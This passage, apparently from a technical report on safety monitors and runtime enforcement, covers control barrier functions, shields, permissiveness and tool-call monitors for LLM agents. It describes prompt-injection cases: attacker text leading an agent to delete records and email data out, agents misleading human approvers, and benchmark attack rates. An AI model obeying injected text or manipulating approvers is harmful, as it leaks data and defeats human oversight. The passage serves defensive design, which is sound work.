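For collisions, Masson also has to assume that an operating rule keeps vehicles off the runway, that lamps and other low obstacles do not move, and that people walk at no more than about 5 km/h. Contact with a robot that is standing still does not count as a collision. With the braking figures assumed above, the robot takes 1.7 seconds to stop from top speed, and a person walking towards it covers 2.4 metres in that time. The monitor must therefore intervene at 3.8 metres instead of 1.4. Somebody running at 3 metres per second would cover 5.1 metres, which the 3.8-metre threshold does not allow for.

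### Control barrier functions

Under the SMOF rule, the robot drives freely until it crosses a threshold and then brakes. A control barrier function makes the correction gradual. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, describe the safe set by a function $h$ that is zero or positive inside the set and negative outside. The function is a control barrier function if the agent always has some control input $u$ for which

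$$\dot h(x,u) \ge -\alpha(h(x)).$$

Here $x$ is the state, $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The inequality allows $h$ to fall quickly well inside the set, more slowly as the agent nears the edge, and not at all at the edge. The permitted inputs in each state are those that satisfy the inequality.

For the runway robot at distance $d$ from a prohibited zone, and ignoring the reaction time to keep the algebra short, a suitable function is

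$$h = d - \frac{v^2}{2b}.$$

This is the distance that would remain if the robot braked as hard as it could from now on. If $u$ is the robot's acceleration and $\alpha(h)$ is simply a constant $\alpha$ times $h$, the condition becomes

$$u \le b\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

With $b = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ per second and a speed of 1 metre per second, the robot may still accelerate when it is 3 metres from the zone. At 1.5 metres it may keep its speed but not increase it. At 1 metre it has to brake at half strength, and at 0.5 metres at full strength. If the agent requests an acceleration above the limit, the controller uses the closest permitted value.

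An older condition required $\dot h \ge 0$ everywhere. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) criticises this as too restrictive inside the set. In the example, the older condition would make the robot brake at full strength whenever it moved towards the zone, even from a kilometre away.

Finding a suitable $h$ is the hard part. The distance $d$ alone is not enough, because a robot with limited brakes may be outside a zone but unable to avoid entering it. Ames and colleagues describe a general construction. The designer chooses an evasive manoeuvre, such as braking or swerving, and sets $h$ to the smallest safety margin that would occur if the robot carried out that manoeuvre from its current state. Choosing full braking gives the function above. Under mild mathematical conditions, a poor manoeuvre still gives a valid function, but the safe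 set is smaller.

The basic equation describes only the system under control, so the designer has to add any other actors and specify how they may move. For a car following another, Ames and colleagues use $h = D - \tau v$, where $D$ is the gap and $v$ is the follower's speed. Keeping $h \geq 0$ maintains a gap of at least $\tau$ seconds, which is enough only if the car in front does not brake much harder than the one behind can.

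### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

On a public road, whether a safe set exists depends on what is assumed about other actors. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) considers a car surrounded by other cars on a motorway. The car cannot ensure that none of them hits it. If the model let other drivers make every physically possible move, the algorithm would remove such states and then the states that lead to them, until the car would not be permitted to leave the parking lot.

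The three researchers, who worked at the driver-assistance company Mobileye, therefore limit what other drivers can do in the model and aim for a weaker guarantee. Their approach, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), is meant to ensure that the car never causes a collision, though someone else may still cause one. It formalises the legal duty to take reasonable care.

For two cars in one lane, the minimum safe gap is

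$$d_{\min} = \max\left\{0,\; v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right\}.$$

The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. The rear car takes a time $\rho$ to respond, may accelerate at up to $a$ during that time, and then brakes at a rate of at least $b_{\min}$. The front car brakes at a rate of at most $b_{\max}$. For example, if both cars travel at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with $\rho = 0.5$ seconds, $a = 2$, $b_{\min} = 4$ and $b_{\max} = 8$ metres per second squared, the safe gap is 40.4 metres.

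In *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), the rear car may accelerate or brake freely within its mechanical limits while the gap is safe. Once the gap becomes unsafe, the car must give the "proper response". It may accelerate at no more than $a$ during the response time, and must then brake at $b_{\min}$ or more until the gap is safe again or the car has stopped. It may not set off again while the gap is unsafe. The proof that the rear car never hits the car in front is by induction. The car starts with a safe gap, and each proper response prevents a collision until the gap is safe again or the car is standing still.

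This proof fails if the front car brakes harder than $b_{\max}$ or reverses. If the front car in the example braked at 10 metres per second squared, the safe gap would be 45.4 metres, so a car that kept to 40.4 would be 5 metres short. The designers could choose a higher $b_{\max}$, but if they made it infinite, every driver would have to treat the car ahead as stationary. At 72 km/h that means a gap of 65.4 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say that traffic could not flow normally. They want regulators to set these values, because the values determine what one driver may assume about another. *Formal Modelling of Safety Architecture for Responsibility-Aware Autonomous Vehicle via Event-B Refinement* (2024) also points out that the proofs constrain all traffic participants, not just the automated car.

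RSS also avoids much of the computation. The car calculates an acceleration limit for each nearby vehicle separately and obeys the strictest one. This works because the rules are written so that two limits cannot conflict. If the rules also required a car to speed up when another vehicle approached fast from behind, it could have to do so while the car in front was braking, and the software would have to consider all the vehicles together.

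### When the model is wrong or the sensors are noisy

These guarantees hold only if the model is accurate, and Alshiekh and colleagues build this limit into their game. If the tank behaves in a way the abstraction does not allow, the game counts as won and the shield is no longer required to keep the tank safe. For example, if the inflow reached 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. The shield can still detect such an event, because the observed change is impossible under its model. A team can use this signal to stop the agent and correct the model.

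An incorrect value in the calculation can be as dangerous as a missing event. Suppose rain halves the runway robot's braking rate to 0.5 metres per second squared. From top speed, the robot then needs 2.38 metres to stop. If it starts to react at 1.40 metres, the distance given by the original calculation, it enters the prohibited zone at about 1 metre per second. The designers should therefore use the weakest braking they expect anywhere in the operational design domain.

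When sensors are noisy, the monitor should likewise permit an action only if it would be permissible in every state that fits the readings. If the robot's position may be wrong by 0.2 metres and its speed by 0.1 metres per second, a robot measured at 1.4 metres per second could be moving at 1.5. Allowing for both errors raises the required distance from 1.40 to 1.78 metres. Similarly, an office agent that cannot tell whether the channel is open has to assume that it is, and so must not read the file.

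Ames and colleagues point out an advantage of barrier functions: if noise pushes the system out of the safe set, $h$ becomes negative and the condition requires it to rise, so the controller steers the system back. This only works if the system can physically return. For the robot, a negative $h$ means that full braking is no longer enough, and the condition requires stronger braking than the robot can produce. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows that under disturbances a relaxed version of the set can stay invariant. Designers therefore have to choose the original set with enough margin that the relaxed version still contains no hazardous state.

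### When there are too many states

The computation required is proportional to the number of states, which multiplies with each added variable. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, use a model race car with five variables, two for position and one each for heading, speed and rate of turn. With 100 values per variable, a grid has 10 billion cells. Adding a second such car raises the total to $10^{20}$.

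Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, the usual way to compute the safe set of a continuous system, runs into this limit. Let $l(x)$ be the distance from state $x$ to failure, with negative values for failed states. The method computes for every state

$$V(x) = \sup_{u}\,\min_{\tau \ge 0}\, l(x(\tau)),$$

which is the smallest distance to failure along the path, under the best possible control. A state is in the safe set if $V(x)$ is zero or more. The result is the largest safe set, just as in the finite case. Wang and colleagues recommend computing it on a grid when the system has few variables and known equations. When it has many, they favour methods that train a neural network to approximate $V$ or a barrier function.

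Masson had a related problem with SMOF. A simple collision model with a single obstacle had 16 warning states. A more realistic model with several occupied zones around the robot had 94. In each warning state, the monitor can use a full stop, a restriction on turning right, both or neither, which gives about $4 \times 10^{56}$ possible strategies for the larger model. The software discards most of them without checking each one, but its thorough search still did not finish in a realistic time. A faster search ended after 4 minutes without finding a solution.

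One way to reduce the number of states is to group them. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that divides a continuous state space into cells and solves the safety game for them. The tool uses simulation to estimate which cells can be reached from each cell, so the shield may permit a dangerous action if the simulations miss a rare transition. It then merges neighbouring cells with the same permitted actions into a compact decision tree. *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) suggests using small cells only where they matter most, such as near the edge of the safe set. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) instead describes a method that splits the problem into parts and computes their shields in parallel.

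Neural networks can handle much larger problems. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate results on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. They also applied their method to model car racing, with more than 16,000 input values from the car's viewpoint. However, accurate benchmark results don't prove that a computed safe set is correct. Near the edge of the set, where $V$ is close to zero, a small error can make an unsafe state look safe.

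*ConDR* (2026) trains the network to overestimate the unsafe set. This causes more false alarms but is meant to keep the network from classifying unsafe states as safe. Training does not guarantee that the network overestimates the set everywhere, so this still has to be checked. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) presents such a check for neural barrier functions. It divides the state space into regions, subdivides them where necessary, and can verify significantly larger networks than earlier checks that used logic solvers.

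### What probabilistic shields give up

The basic algorithm treats an outcome with a probability of one in a billion like any other possible outcome. As Heck and colleagues note, a classical shield may therefore block most actions. A probabilistic shield gives the agent more freedom by only limiting the probability of a bad state, but that makes it much harder to decide whether to allow a single action.

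Heck and colleagues prove that no shield can guarantee a limit on the probability of disaster and also leave alone every agent that meets the limit. In a simplified version of their example, a coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms. Each room has a safe door and a door that always leads to disaster, and the permitted probability of disaster is 0.5. An agent that would take the bad door in only one of the rooms meets the limit, but an agent that would take it in both does not. When an agent reaches for the bad door in one room, the shield cannot observe what it would have done in the other. If the shield allows the bad door in both rooms, some agents exceed the limit. If it blocks the bad door in either room, it interferes with an agent that meets the limit.

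A common shortcut is to compare each action with the safest one available and block it if it adds too much risk. This gives no guarantee for the whole task. If a shield allows 1 percentage point of extra risk at every step, an agent that takes such a risk 50 times in a row has a 39 per cent chance of disaster.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does provide a formal bound. The agent carries a "safety level", the amount of risk it may still take. When it acts, it assigns a level to each possible next state. In the example, it would have to decide before the coin toss whether to reserve the whole allowance for the first room. This removes the shield's uncertainty about the other room, but the agent has to plan its risks in advance.

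Probabilistic shields also need a model that gives the probability of each outcome, whereas the basic algorithm needs only the possible outcomes. If the coin actually sends the agent to the first room 70 per cent of the time, an agent that takes the bad door only in that room exceeds the limit, even though the model lists every possible outcome correctly.

Heck and colleagues offer a compromise that is still guaranteed to be safe if the model is correct. Their shield starts out cautious and permits more sequences of actions as it processes records of what the agent tries to do. It can run while these records accumulate, but it may need a great many of them before the agent has much freedom.

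## Restricting the agent no more than necessary

The safe set marks how much an agent may do before it risks reaching a hazard, but few agents get exactly that much freedom. A monitor that can intervene only crudely, such as by stopping a robot completely, prevents useful work along with dangerous actions. A team may also forbid seemingly harmless actions because the agent has no use for them. The control engineer's principle that an agent should face no unnecessary restriction is easy to confuse with the security engineer's principle that it should have no unnecessary freedom.

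### Two meanings of "necessary"

In Ramadge and Wonham's supervisory control theory, a good supervisor is maximally permissive. It disables an event only if the event could lead to a violation of the specification, and leaves all other events enabled, whether or not anyone needs them.

Security engineers ask for a reason for each permission. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a paper about computers that hold many people's data, recommends giving every program and user only the access the job requires, a principle called least privilege. It also recommends refusing access by default, so a program has none until somebody grants it.

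"Least agency" applies similar reasoning to an agent's autonomy. The term comes from the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), which publishes lists of software security risks and released one for AI agents in December 2025. HUMAN Security's *The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (2025) describes it as giving agents no more autonomy than the business problem justifies. According to ThreatLocker, another security vendor, this means limiting what an agent can invoke, under what conditions it can do so, and which actions it can take without oversight.

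An agent can have only the access it needs and still have too much autonomy. The calendar agent needs the tool that changes events, so the team can grant it that tool under least privilege. Under least agency, the team also has to decide whether the agent may move a meeting on its own or only propose a new time.

### An action that is neither dangerous nor needed

Suppose the calendar agent's software includes a tool that exports the whole calendar to a file on the company's server. The hazard analysis found nothing wrong with the tool, so maximal permissiveness allows the export. Least privilege forbids it because the agent can resolve scheduling conflicts without the tool.

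| Action | Example | Maximal permissiveness | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|
| No known danger, needed | Listing the day's events | Allow | Allow |
| No known danger, not needed | Exporting the calendar | Allow | Forbid |
| Dangerous, not needed | Emailing the calendar to strangers | Forbid | Forbid |
| Dangerous, needed | Emailing Bob after reading private events | Forbid | Allow |

The last row shows why least privilege cannot replace a hazard analysis. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by a co-lead of the OWASP list, describes an agent with a tool that accepts requests such as "clean old items and provide a summary". An attacker's text tricks the agent into treating valid records as old. The agent deletes them, then uses its email tool to send the summary and the data to an outsider. Every call is within the agent's permissions. Maximally permissive limits would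 prevent the leak to Bob, but they would also block the notification he needs unless the team hides private events from the LLM.

For the export tool, the choice between maximal permissiveness and least privilege depends on which of the team's lists is more likely to be incomplete. Maximal permissiveness relies on the list of hazards, so if the analysts didn't know that a backup service copies the server's files to another company, the export leaks the calendar. Teams often discover an overlooked hazard only through an accident. Least privilege relies on the list of needs, and if that list is incomplete, the team soon finds out because the agent fails at some task and a user complains. If an action really is unnecessary, forbidding it doesn't make the agent less useful, so even a small chance of an overlooked hazard is reason enough to forbid it.

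This argument is weaker for vehicles. Nobody can list in advance every combination of position, speed and steering that a car will need, and an unusual swerve may prevent a crash. Engineers also understand braking distances better than they understand the side effects of an office tool. A car should therefore have all the freedom that a cautious physical model allows. Least privilege is the better default for an office agent because its tasks are usually more predictable, it reads text that an attacker may have written, and removing a tool has little downside.

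A general-purpose assistant is harder to restrict in this way because its owner does not know what future tasks will require. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* compares control boundaries, including one that combines "task-scoped authority" with an independent approval boundary. If a user asks the assistant to move the noon meeting with Bob, such authority could let it read and change that event and email Bob, and could expire when the task ends.

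A team can also use both principles by computing the permitted actions $K(s)$ from the hazards and then removing those the task doesn't need. As long as each state keeps at least one permitted action, the agent stays in the safe set, because every remaining action leads there. But a list of needed actions drawn up from normal tasks can easily leave some states with none. For instance, a drone doesn't need to turn back to deliver a parcel, but if the list omits turning back, the drone may end up facing a building and have no permitted action.

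### When there is a single least restrictive solution

If a rule only forbids hazardous states and the monitor can observe the full state, one solution is less restrictive than all the others. Suppose one safe monitor keeps an agent within a set of states $P_1$, and another keeps it within $P_2$. From any state in $P_1$, some action keeps the agent in $P_1$, and the same is true of $P_2$. So from any state in the combined set $P_1 \cup P_2$, some action keeps the agent in the combined set, which also contains no hazardous states. Combining the sets from all safe designs gives the largest safe set, which is the one the algorithm finds by removing states. This set includes whatever any safe design permits, so nobody has to choose between designs.

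A monitor that cannot distinguish the states may have no such solution. The simplest case is a fixed permission list, which permits the same actions in every state. Suppose the office agent starts with the private file unread and the outside channel closed. If the list permits both reading the file and opening the channel, the agent can do both and the data may leak, so the list must leave out one of the two actions.

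| Fixed list | What the agent can do | What it can never do |
|---|---|---|
| Read, discard, close, wait | Work with private files | Use the outside service |
| Open, discard, close, wait | Use the outside service | Work with private files |

Adding the missing action to either list makes the leak possible again, so maximal permissiveness gives no reason to prefer one list over the other. The team has to choose based on what the agent is for. An agent that summarises personnel files needs the list that allows reading, and one that books travel on outside websites needs the list that allows opening them.

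A monitor with a little memory could let the agent take either of the two actions first, and then forbid the other for the rest of the session. This rule permits everything that either list permits, and still prevents the leak. It is stricter than the constraint model computed from all four states, under which the agent may discard the data and then open the channel. But the monitor must then know that the data are gone, which is hard to establish while the text is still in an LLM's working context. Ending the session and clearing that context is simpler. Saltzer and Schroeder call this aim confinement, which means giving a borrowed program access to data while ensuring that it cannot release them.

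A rule about what must eventually happen also has no least restrictive solution. Suppose the calendar agent must email Bob at some point. A monitor that allows a delay of two days is less restrictive than one that allows a single day, and any limit can be extended by another day. But a monitor with no limit would let the agent put the email off forever. Adding a deadline restores a least restrictive solution, because the monitor can then keep the agent from reaching a state where the deadline has passed and Bob has no email.

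Limits on probability cause the same difficulty. In the coin-toss example from Heck and colleagues, a shield can safely allow the bad door in either room, but not in both.

### How SMOF tests permissiveness

A monitor also needs a way to enforce its rules, and in the Safety Monitoring Framework (SMOF) it can use only the interventions that the engineers provide, such as braking. Keeping the brakes on permanently would be safe but would make the robot useless. SMOF therefore searches for strategies that pass tests of both safety and permissiveness.

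The tests assume that a versatile robot can do its work if it can still reach a wide range of states. Masson writes them in computation tree logic, a notation for the different ways a system may develop. $\mathbf{EF}\,s$ means that the system can reach state $s$ on at least one path, and $\mathbf{AG}$ means that a statement holds at every point on all paths. For every non-catastrophic state $s$:

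- universal permissiveness requires $\mathbf{AG}(\mathbf{EF}\,s)$, so the robot can reach $s$ from wherever it may be;
- simple permissiveness requires only $\mathbf{EF}\,s$, so the robot can reach $s$ from its starting state.

A strategy is universally permissive if it leaves some route between every two states, even a long detour. It may still block shorter routes that were safe, so it is not necessarily maximally permissive. SMOF can separately filter its results for minimal strategies, in which removing any intervention would violate the invariant. There may be several minimal strategies.

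The runway robot's prohibited zone shows how a sensible strategy can fail the universal test. The monitor observes whether the robot is far from the zone, close to it or inside it, and whether the robot is moving. It can intervene only by bringing the robot to a full stop. SMOF found no strategy that passed the universal test. The obvious one, stopping the robot whenever it comes close, fails because the robot has to move to get away from the zone, and the monitor keeps it stopped for as long as it is close.

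| Where the robot is | Other states it can still reach |
|---|---|
| Far away, stopped | All three |
| Far away, moving | All three |
| Close, moving | Close, stopped |
| Close, stopped | None |

When Masson required only simple permissiveness, meaning that the robot can reach all four states from the start, SMOF returned the expected strategy. In practice, a person has to move the robot to an authorised area and restart it after each stop. The work usually takes place between 1 and 4 a.m., so two stops that each require the operator to walk 33 minutes along the runway could use up more than a third of the night's working time.

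Masson objects that engineers cannot tell from simple permissiveness how much they have lost. A strategy that makes one state hard to return to gets the same result as one that leaves every state reachable only from the start. With four states, an engineer can draw the table above by hand, but that becomes impractical for larger models. Masson therefore added a diagnosis tool to SMOF that helps engineers see why a strategy fails the permissiveness requirement.

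### Three ways to free the robot

Masson distinguishes interlocks, which prevent a change, from safety actions, which may bring the system back to a safe state. A full stop near the prohibited zone has the effect of an interlock, because it holds the robot in a warning state. Engineers can improve the monitor by having it block only movement towards the zone, which would let the robot turn round and leave.

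One example is a KUKA factory robot whose arm must not be extended while its platform is moving too fast. With braking as the only intervention, SMOF found a strategy that was safe but not permissive. With a second intervention, it found one that was both. However, someone has to build each new intervention into the real robot and show that it works. Masson wants the monitor's logic to stay simple because it is the last barrier before an accident, and a monitor that has to determine directions is more complicated than one that cuts the power.

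The team can also replace the general test with one based on the robot's tasks. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems*, a 2018 paper by Masson and five colleagues, does this and reports that SMOF then finds more strategies. For the runway robot, the engineers might require that it can always stop, and that it can drive at measuring speed from any position outside the warning margin. The full-stop strategy meets both requirements. Engineers may be tempted to adjust the requirements until their existing strategy meets them, so they should base each requirement on the description of the robot's work and write it down before they look at the results.

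Finally, the team can accept that a person has to rescue the robot. This is reasonable if stops are rare and somebody is available, but the team then needs an operating rule to make up for a technical limit. "Operator unavailable" was one of the ten hazards in Masson's analysis, and a monitor that relies on rescue makes that hazard more serious.

### Choosing between safety controllers by cost

When several strategies are available, engineers can compare what they cost. Gleirscher and Calinescu (2020), in *Safety Controller Synthesis for Collaborative Robots*, studied a manufacturing cell at a British company where an operator, a robot arm and a spot welder work on the same parts. The existing safeguards trigger an emergency stop if someone approaches the welder or reaches into the workbench while the machines are active. Gleirscher and Calinescu instead match the response to the hazard:

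| Hazard | Response | When normal work resumes |
|---|---|---|
| Operator and robot use the workbench at the same time | Robot stops but stays powered | Operator has left the workbench |
| Operator reaches into the workbench while the robot is elsewhere | Robot limits its force if it brings a part to the bench | Operator has left the workbench |
| Operator is in the safeguarded area while the machines are active | Welder switches off; robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance | Operator has left and acknowledged the warning |
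| Operator is close to the active welder | Welder switches off; robot stops | Operator has left and the cell has been reset |

The last column deals with the problem that stranded the runway robot, because the controller includes a way back to normal work.

For each response, the engineers can define alternatives and score them for disruption, nuisance to the operator and effort. *YAP* (Gleirscher, 2020) describes software that combines these options with a model of the manufacturing process. A second program, PRISM, then searches the resulting Markov decision process for a policy. The chosen controller has to meet the safety constraints and be Pareto-optimal, meaning no alternative is better on one criterion without being worse on another. One search for the best combination of effort and nuisance returned five such controllers, so engineers still have to decide how much nuisance to accept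 for a given reduction in effort.

Gleirscher and Calinescu built seven models, adding one hazard or accident at a time, and ran three searches on each. The first favoured heavy use of the safety controller, the second productivity, and the third good scores for effort and nuisance. They then calculated the probability of returning from a detected hazard to a safe state without an accident. The table gives the lowest and average probability over the hazardous states in each case.

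| Added to the model | Heavy use of the controller | Productivity | Effort and nuisance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator close to the active welder | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Operator in the safeguarded area | 0.07 / 0.66 | 0 / 0.88 | 0.95 / 0.98 |
| Injury from welding sparks | 0 / 0.29 | 0 / 0.80 | 1 / 1 |
| Operator and robot both at the workbench | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Operator at the workbench, robot elsewhere | 1 / 1 | 0 / 0.71 | 1 / 1 |
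| Robot touches the operator | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| Robot collides hard with the operator | 0 / 0.94 | 0 / 0.72 | 1 / 1 |

In four of the seven models, the search for productivity produced a policy with at least one hazardous state from which an accident was certain. That search had no limit on risk, so PRISM did not reject policies merely because they led to accidents. The method can also search for the highest productivity within stated limits on risk and severity. That would be a fairer test of whether an agent can be both safe and productive, but the results do not include such a search.

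The good results in the last column need some caution because PRISM chose the actions of the operator, the robot and the welder as well as those of the safety controller. Each policy is therefore safe only if those three behave as PRISM chose, whereas a safety game assumes they may do the worst thing possible. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the safety is due to the controller. They attribute the better results to this search rewarding only the controller's actions, so that nothing else competed with them.

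The probabilities also cover only hazards that the sensors have detected. In the model, the range finder misses 5 per cent of the operator's entries, and an undetected approach to the welder has a 20 per cent chance of ending in an accident. These figures are guesses, because no data from the factory were available. Gleirscher and Calinescu assume a 10 per cent chance that the operator enters knowing that the machines are active, whereas Gleirscher uses 20 per cent for a similar error in the same cell.

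They also did not run the controller in the real cell. *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems* (2021) addresses part of this gap with a preliminary method for testing whether the generated code follows the verified model, but the method cannot correct a wrong guess in the model. For now, their study shows how to compare controllers systematically, and its figures are weak evidence of how safe the cell would be.

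### When a restriction causes harm

A restriction can injure people as well as prevent useful work. An aircraft ran off the runway because a safety rule in its software kept the thrust reversers locked, and a shuttle that brakes sharply at an empty roundabout may cause a rear-end collision. These restrictions are dangerous because the designers treated the restricted state as safe when it was not.

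Software agents can cause similar harm. In a hypothetical scenario from Sotiropoulos, an agent that watches a company's network mistakes harmless traffic for a coordinated attack. Other agents accept the alert and automatically shut down services and isolate parts of the network. The scenario shows why "when in doubt, shut it down" is a poor rule for a system that people depend on, such as a hospital's patient records.

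An analyst can look for such cases by treating each of the monitor's interventions as a control action and asking when it would lead to a hazard. For example, the runway robot's full stop would lead to a hazard when an aircraft has to land, so the team should add "robot standing on the runway as an aircraft lands" to the hazardous states. If the model also lets an aircraft arrive at any moment, the algorithm will remove every state in which the robot is too far from the edge to get clear in time. The monitor can't solve this by intervening, so the airport has to guarantee enough warning or keep another runway open.

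Requests for approval are also restrictions, and each one is less effective when there are too many. Saltzer and Schroeder use "prescript" for a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which creates an opportunity for human judgement. People waste that opportunity if they approve requests out of habit, as Doshi and colleagues warn they will.

Suppose the calendar agent asks for approval on each of its 1,000 daily tasks, and each answer takes ten seconds. The reviewer then spends 2.8 hours a day answering. If one email in 1,000 contains a private detail, the reviewer has to spot about one bad email a day among 999 harmless ones. If the agent asks only when it has read a private event, say 20 times a day, the reviewer spends just over three minutes answering, and the bad email is one of 20.

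The wording of a request can also mislead people. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists agents whose confident, polished explanations lead people to approve harmful actions. HUMAN Security adds that the audit trail then shows a human approval, even though the action originated with a manipulated agent. A company that counts approvals as evidence of oversight could therefore become more confident without becoming safer. Neither source measures how often this happens.

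People may also get around a restriction that stops them from doing their work. If the calendar agent can't open attachments, a user may forward them to a private account and use another assistant there, where none of the team's constraints apply. Before tightening a rule, the team should find out what people would do instead, since that may be more dangerous than the action the rule forbids.

### When lost usefulness is the right price

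A team that relaxes its rules whenever users complain will tend to become too permissive, because lost usefulness is visible every day, whereas nobody notices the accidents that the rules prevented.

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the agent's emails would leak a private detail, and that a person needs two minutes to write an email by hand. If the company bans the agent from sending email, its staff will spend about 33 hours writing emails for each leak the ban prevents. That would be too much for lunch invitations but may be reasonable for a clinic whose calendar shows who is receiving psychiatric treatment. People should make this judgement when they write the constraint. If they leave it to the agent, the constraint becomes a penalty that a large enough reward can outweigh.

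When the probability of a leak is unknown, it is better to consider which mistakes can be reversed. A company can lift an unnecessary ban next month, but it can't undo the disclosure of a diagnosis to colleagues. It therefore makes sense to start with the stricter rule, provided that refusing an action leaves everyone safe. Refusing to send a lunch invitation is usually safe, but refusing an action while controlling a vehicle in traffic often isn't.

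OpenAI suggests deciding where to be strict by considering the most consequential outcome an agent can produce before another independent decision is required. An agent that only drafts replies to customers can produce nothing worse than a bad draft, as long as someone reads each draft properly. If it can also send them, it may cause a leak that nobody can undo. The company could let the agent draft freely and require a separate decision before anything is sent, which keeps the agent more useful than restricting what it may write.

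Sometimes the right restriction is not to use an agent. In guidance written with American, Canadian and other agencies, the Australian Signals Directorate advises organisations to consider alternatives to agents for repetitive tasks, including dropping processes of little value, because these may carry less risk. If the calendar agent's main job is to move a weekly meeting whenever it falls on a public holiday, a short program with a list of holidays can do that without reading anyone's appointments.

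## Enforcing the constraints on language-model agents

Once a company has decided what an agent may do, a monitor has to enforce that decision at every step the agent takes. A robot's monitor reads sensors and controls the brakes. For an agent built on an LLM, the monitor sits between the model and its tools and checks each tool call before it runs.

### Calls as actions, histories as states

An LLM's output has no effect outside the conversation until a tool acts on it. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) therefore treats the tool call as the action and writes it as $t(v_1,\dots,v_n)$, the name of a tool with a value for each argument. The arguments matter as much as the name, because sending an email to Bob and sending the same email to a stranger are different actions. AgentBound, a design in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (Kaul, Lan and Gupta, 2026), adds to this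 description the resource the call affects, its declared risk and the circumstances.

*MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) treats finishing a task as an action. The agent must call "done" to finish, and the monitor blocks this call while the agent still has a duty to fulfil, such as making the booking the user asked for.

The state is harder to define, because nobody can read an LLM's intentions from its internal numbers. The monitor has to rely on what it can record: the earlier calls and their results, the origin of each piece of data, and the permissions in force. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) suggests keeping a short summary instead of the whole history. The summary might include the highest sensitivity of any data the agent has read, whether a person has given approval, and the number of steps so far.

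A summary works only if it keeps every detail the rules depend on. One travel manual in Anand and colleagues' work requires a distance check before any booking. If the summary recorded only that a check was done, checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago would also permit booking a flight to Montreal. Their monitor therefore tracks each route separately.

### A prompt is a request

A company can write "never email customer data without approval" into the agent's prompt. This makes such an email less likely, but as Kaptein and colleagues point out, nothing stops the email if the LLM proposes it anyway. A check outside the model runs in the software that executes the agent's tool calls. If the check blocks the call, no email is sent, regardless of the LLM's output. Singapore's framework favors deterministic limits for the same reason.

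The check also has to be unavoidable. Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced compliance, where no call can run without passing the check, from voluntary compliance, where the agent's own code requests the check and could skip it.

Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, compared prompt instructions with checks on tool calls using AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which an attacker has planted instructions in text the agent reads. Without a defence, attacks succeeded in 62.5 per cent of runs. Repeating the user's request in the prompt lowered this to 48.1 per cent, and telling the agent to ignore all other commands lowered it to 41.7 per cent. With Progent's check on tool calls, 7.1 per cent succeeded. Du and colleagues were promoting their own check, RATION, but had no such stake in Progent. Including the rules in the prompt is still worthwhile,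 since an agent given the rules proposes fewer calls that the monitor has to refuse.

### One call from proposal to record

Suppose an airline's agent has to refund a customer. He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, formalise the rule that the amount must come from the reservation record:

$$\forall c \in \text{Refund}\;\; \exists c' \in \text{GetReservation}:\;\; c'.\text{result} \leadsto c.\text{amount} \;\wedge\; c'.\text{id} = c.\text{id}.$$

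For every refund call $c$ there must be a lookup $c'$ of the same reservation, and the amount must derive from the lookup's result (the arrow $\leadsto$). If the LLM proposes a refund of $240, the monitor proceeds as follows:

1. **Intercept.** The software that runs the tools holds the call and passes it to the monitor.
2. **Label.** The monitor establishes whether the 240 came from the reservation record, from the customer's message or from nowhere.
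3. **Evaluate.** It adds the proposed call to the record of completed calls and tests every rule on the result.
4. **Decide.** It allows the call, blocks it, alters it or asks a person.
5. **Record.** After an allowed call, it checks that the tool returned what its description promises. If not, Soteria aborts the run, because its rules then rest on a false model of the tool.

Software can trace a number such as the refund amount fairly easily. Free text is harder, so MENTOR uses a separate LLM to translate it into labelled events, such as the traveller giving an urgent reason for flying business class. A fixed rule then determines from these events what the agent may do.

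Altering a call means finding arguments that the rules permit. If the agent tries to book business class without an urgent reason, MENTOR's solver can look for a permitted class and suggest it to the agent. When several parties have rules about the same call, AgentBound applies the strictest verdict, so a manager's approval cannot authorise a payment that the agent never had permission to make.

### Choosing the fallback

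Control engineers have long had to plan for a main controller that proposes an unsafe action. In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, which uses two controllers. The main one performs well but is too complex to verify fully, so engineers pair it with a simple one that they have verified. A decision module monitors the system's state and switches to the simple controller while that controller can still keep the system out of hazardous states. Engineers now call this approach runtime assurance.

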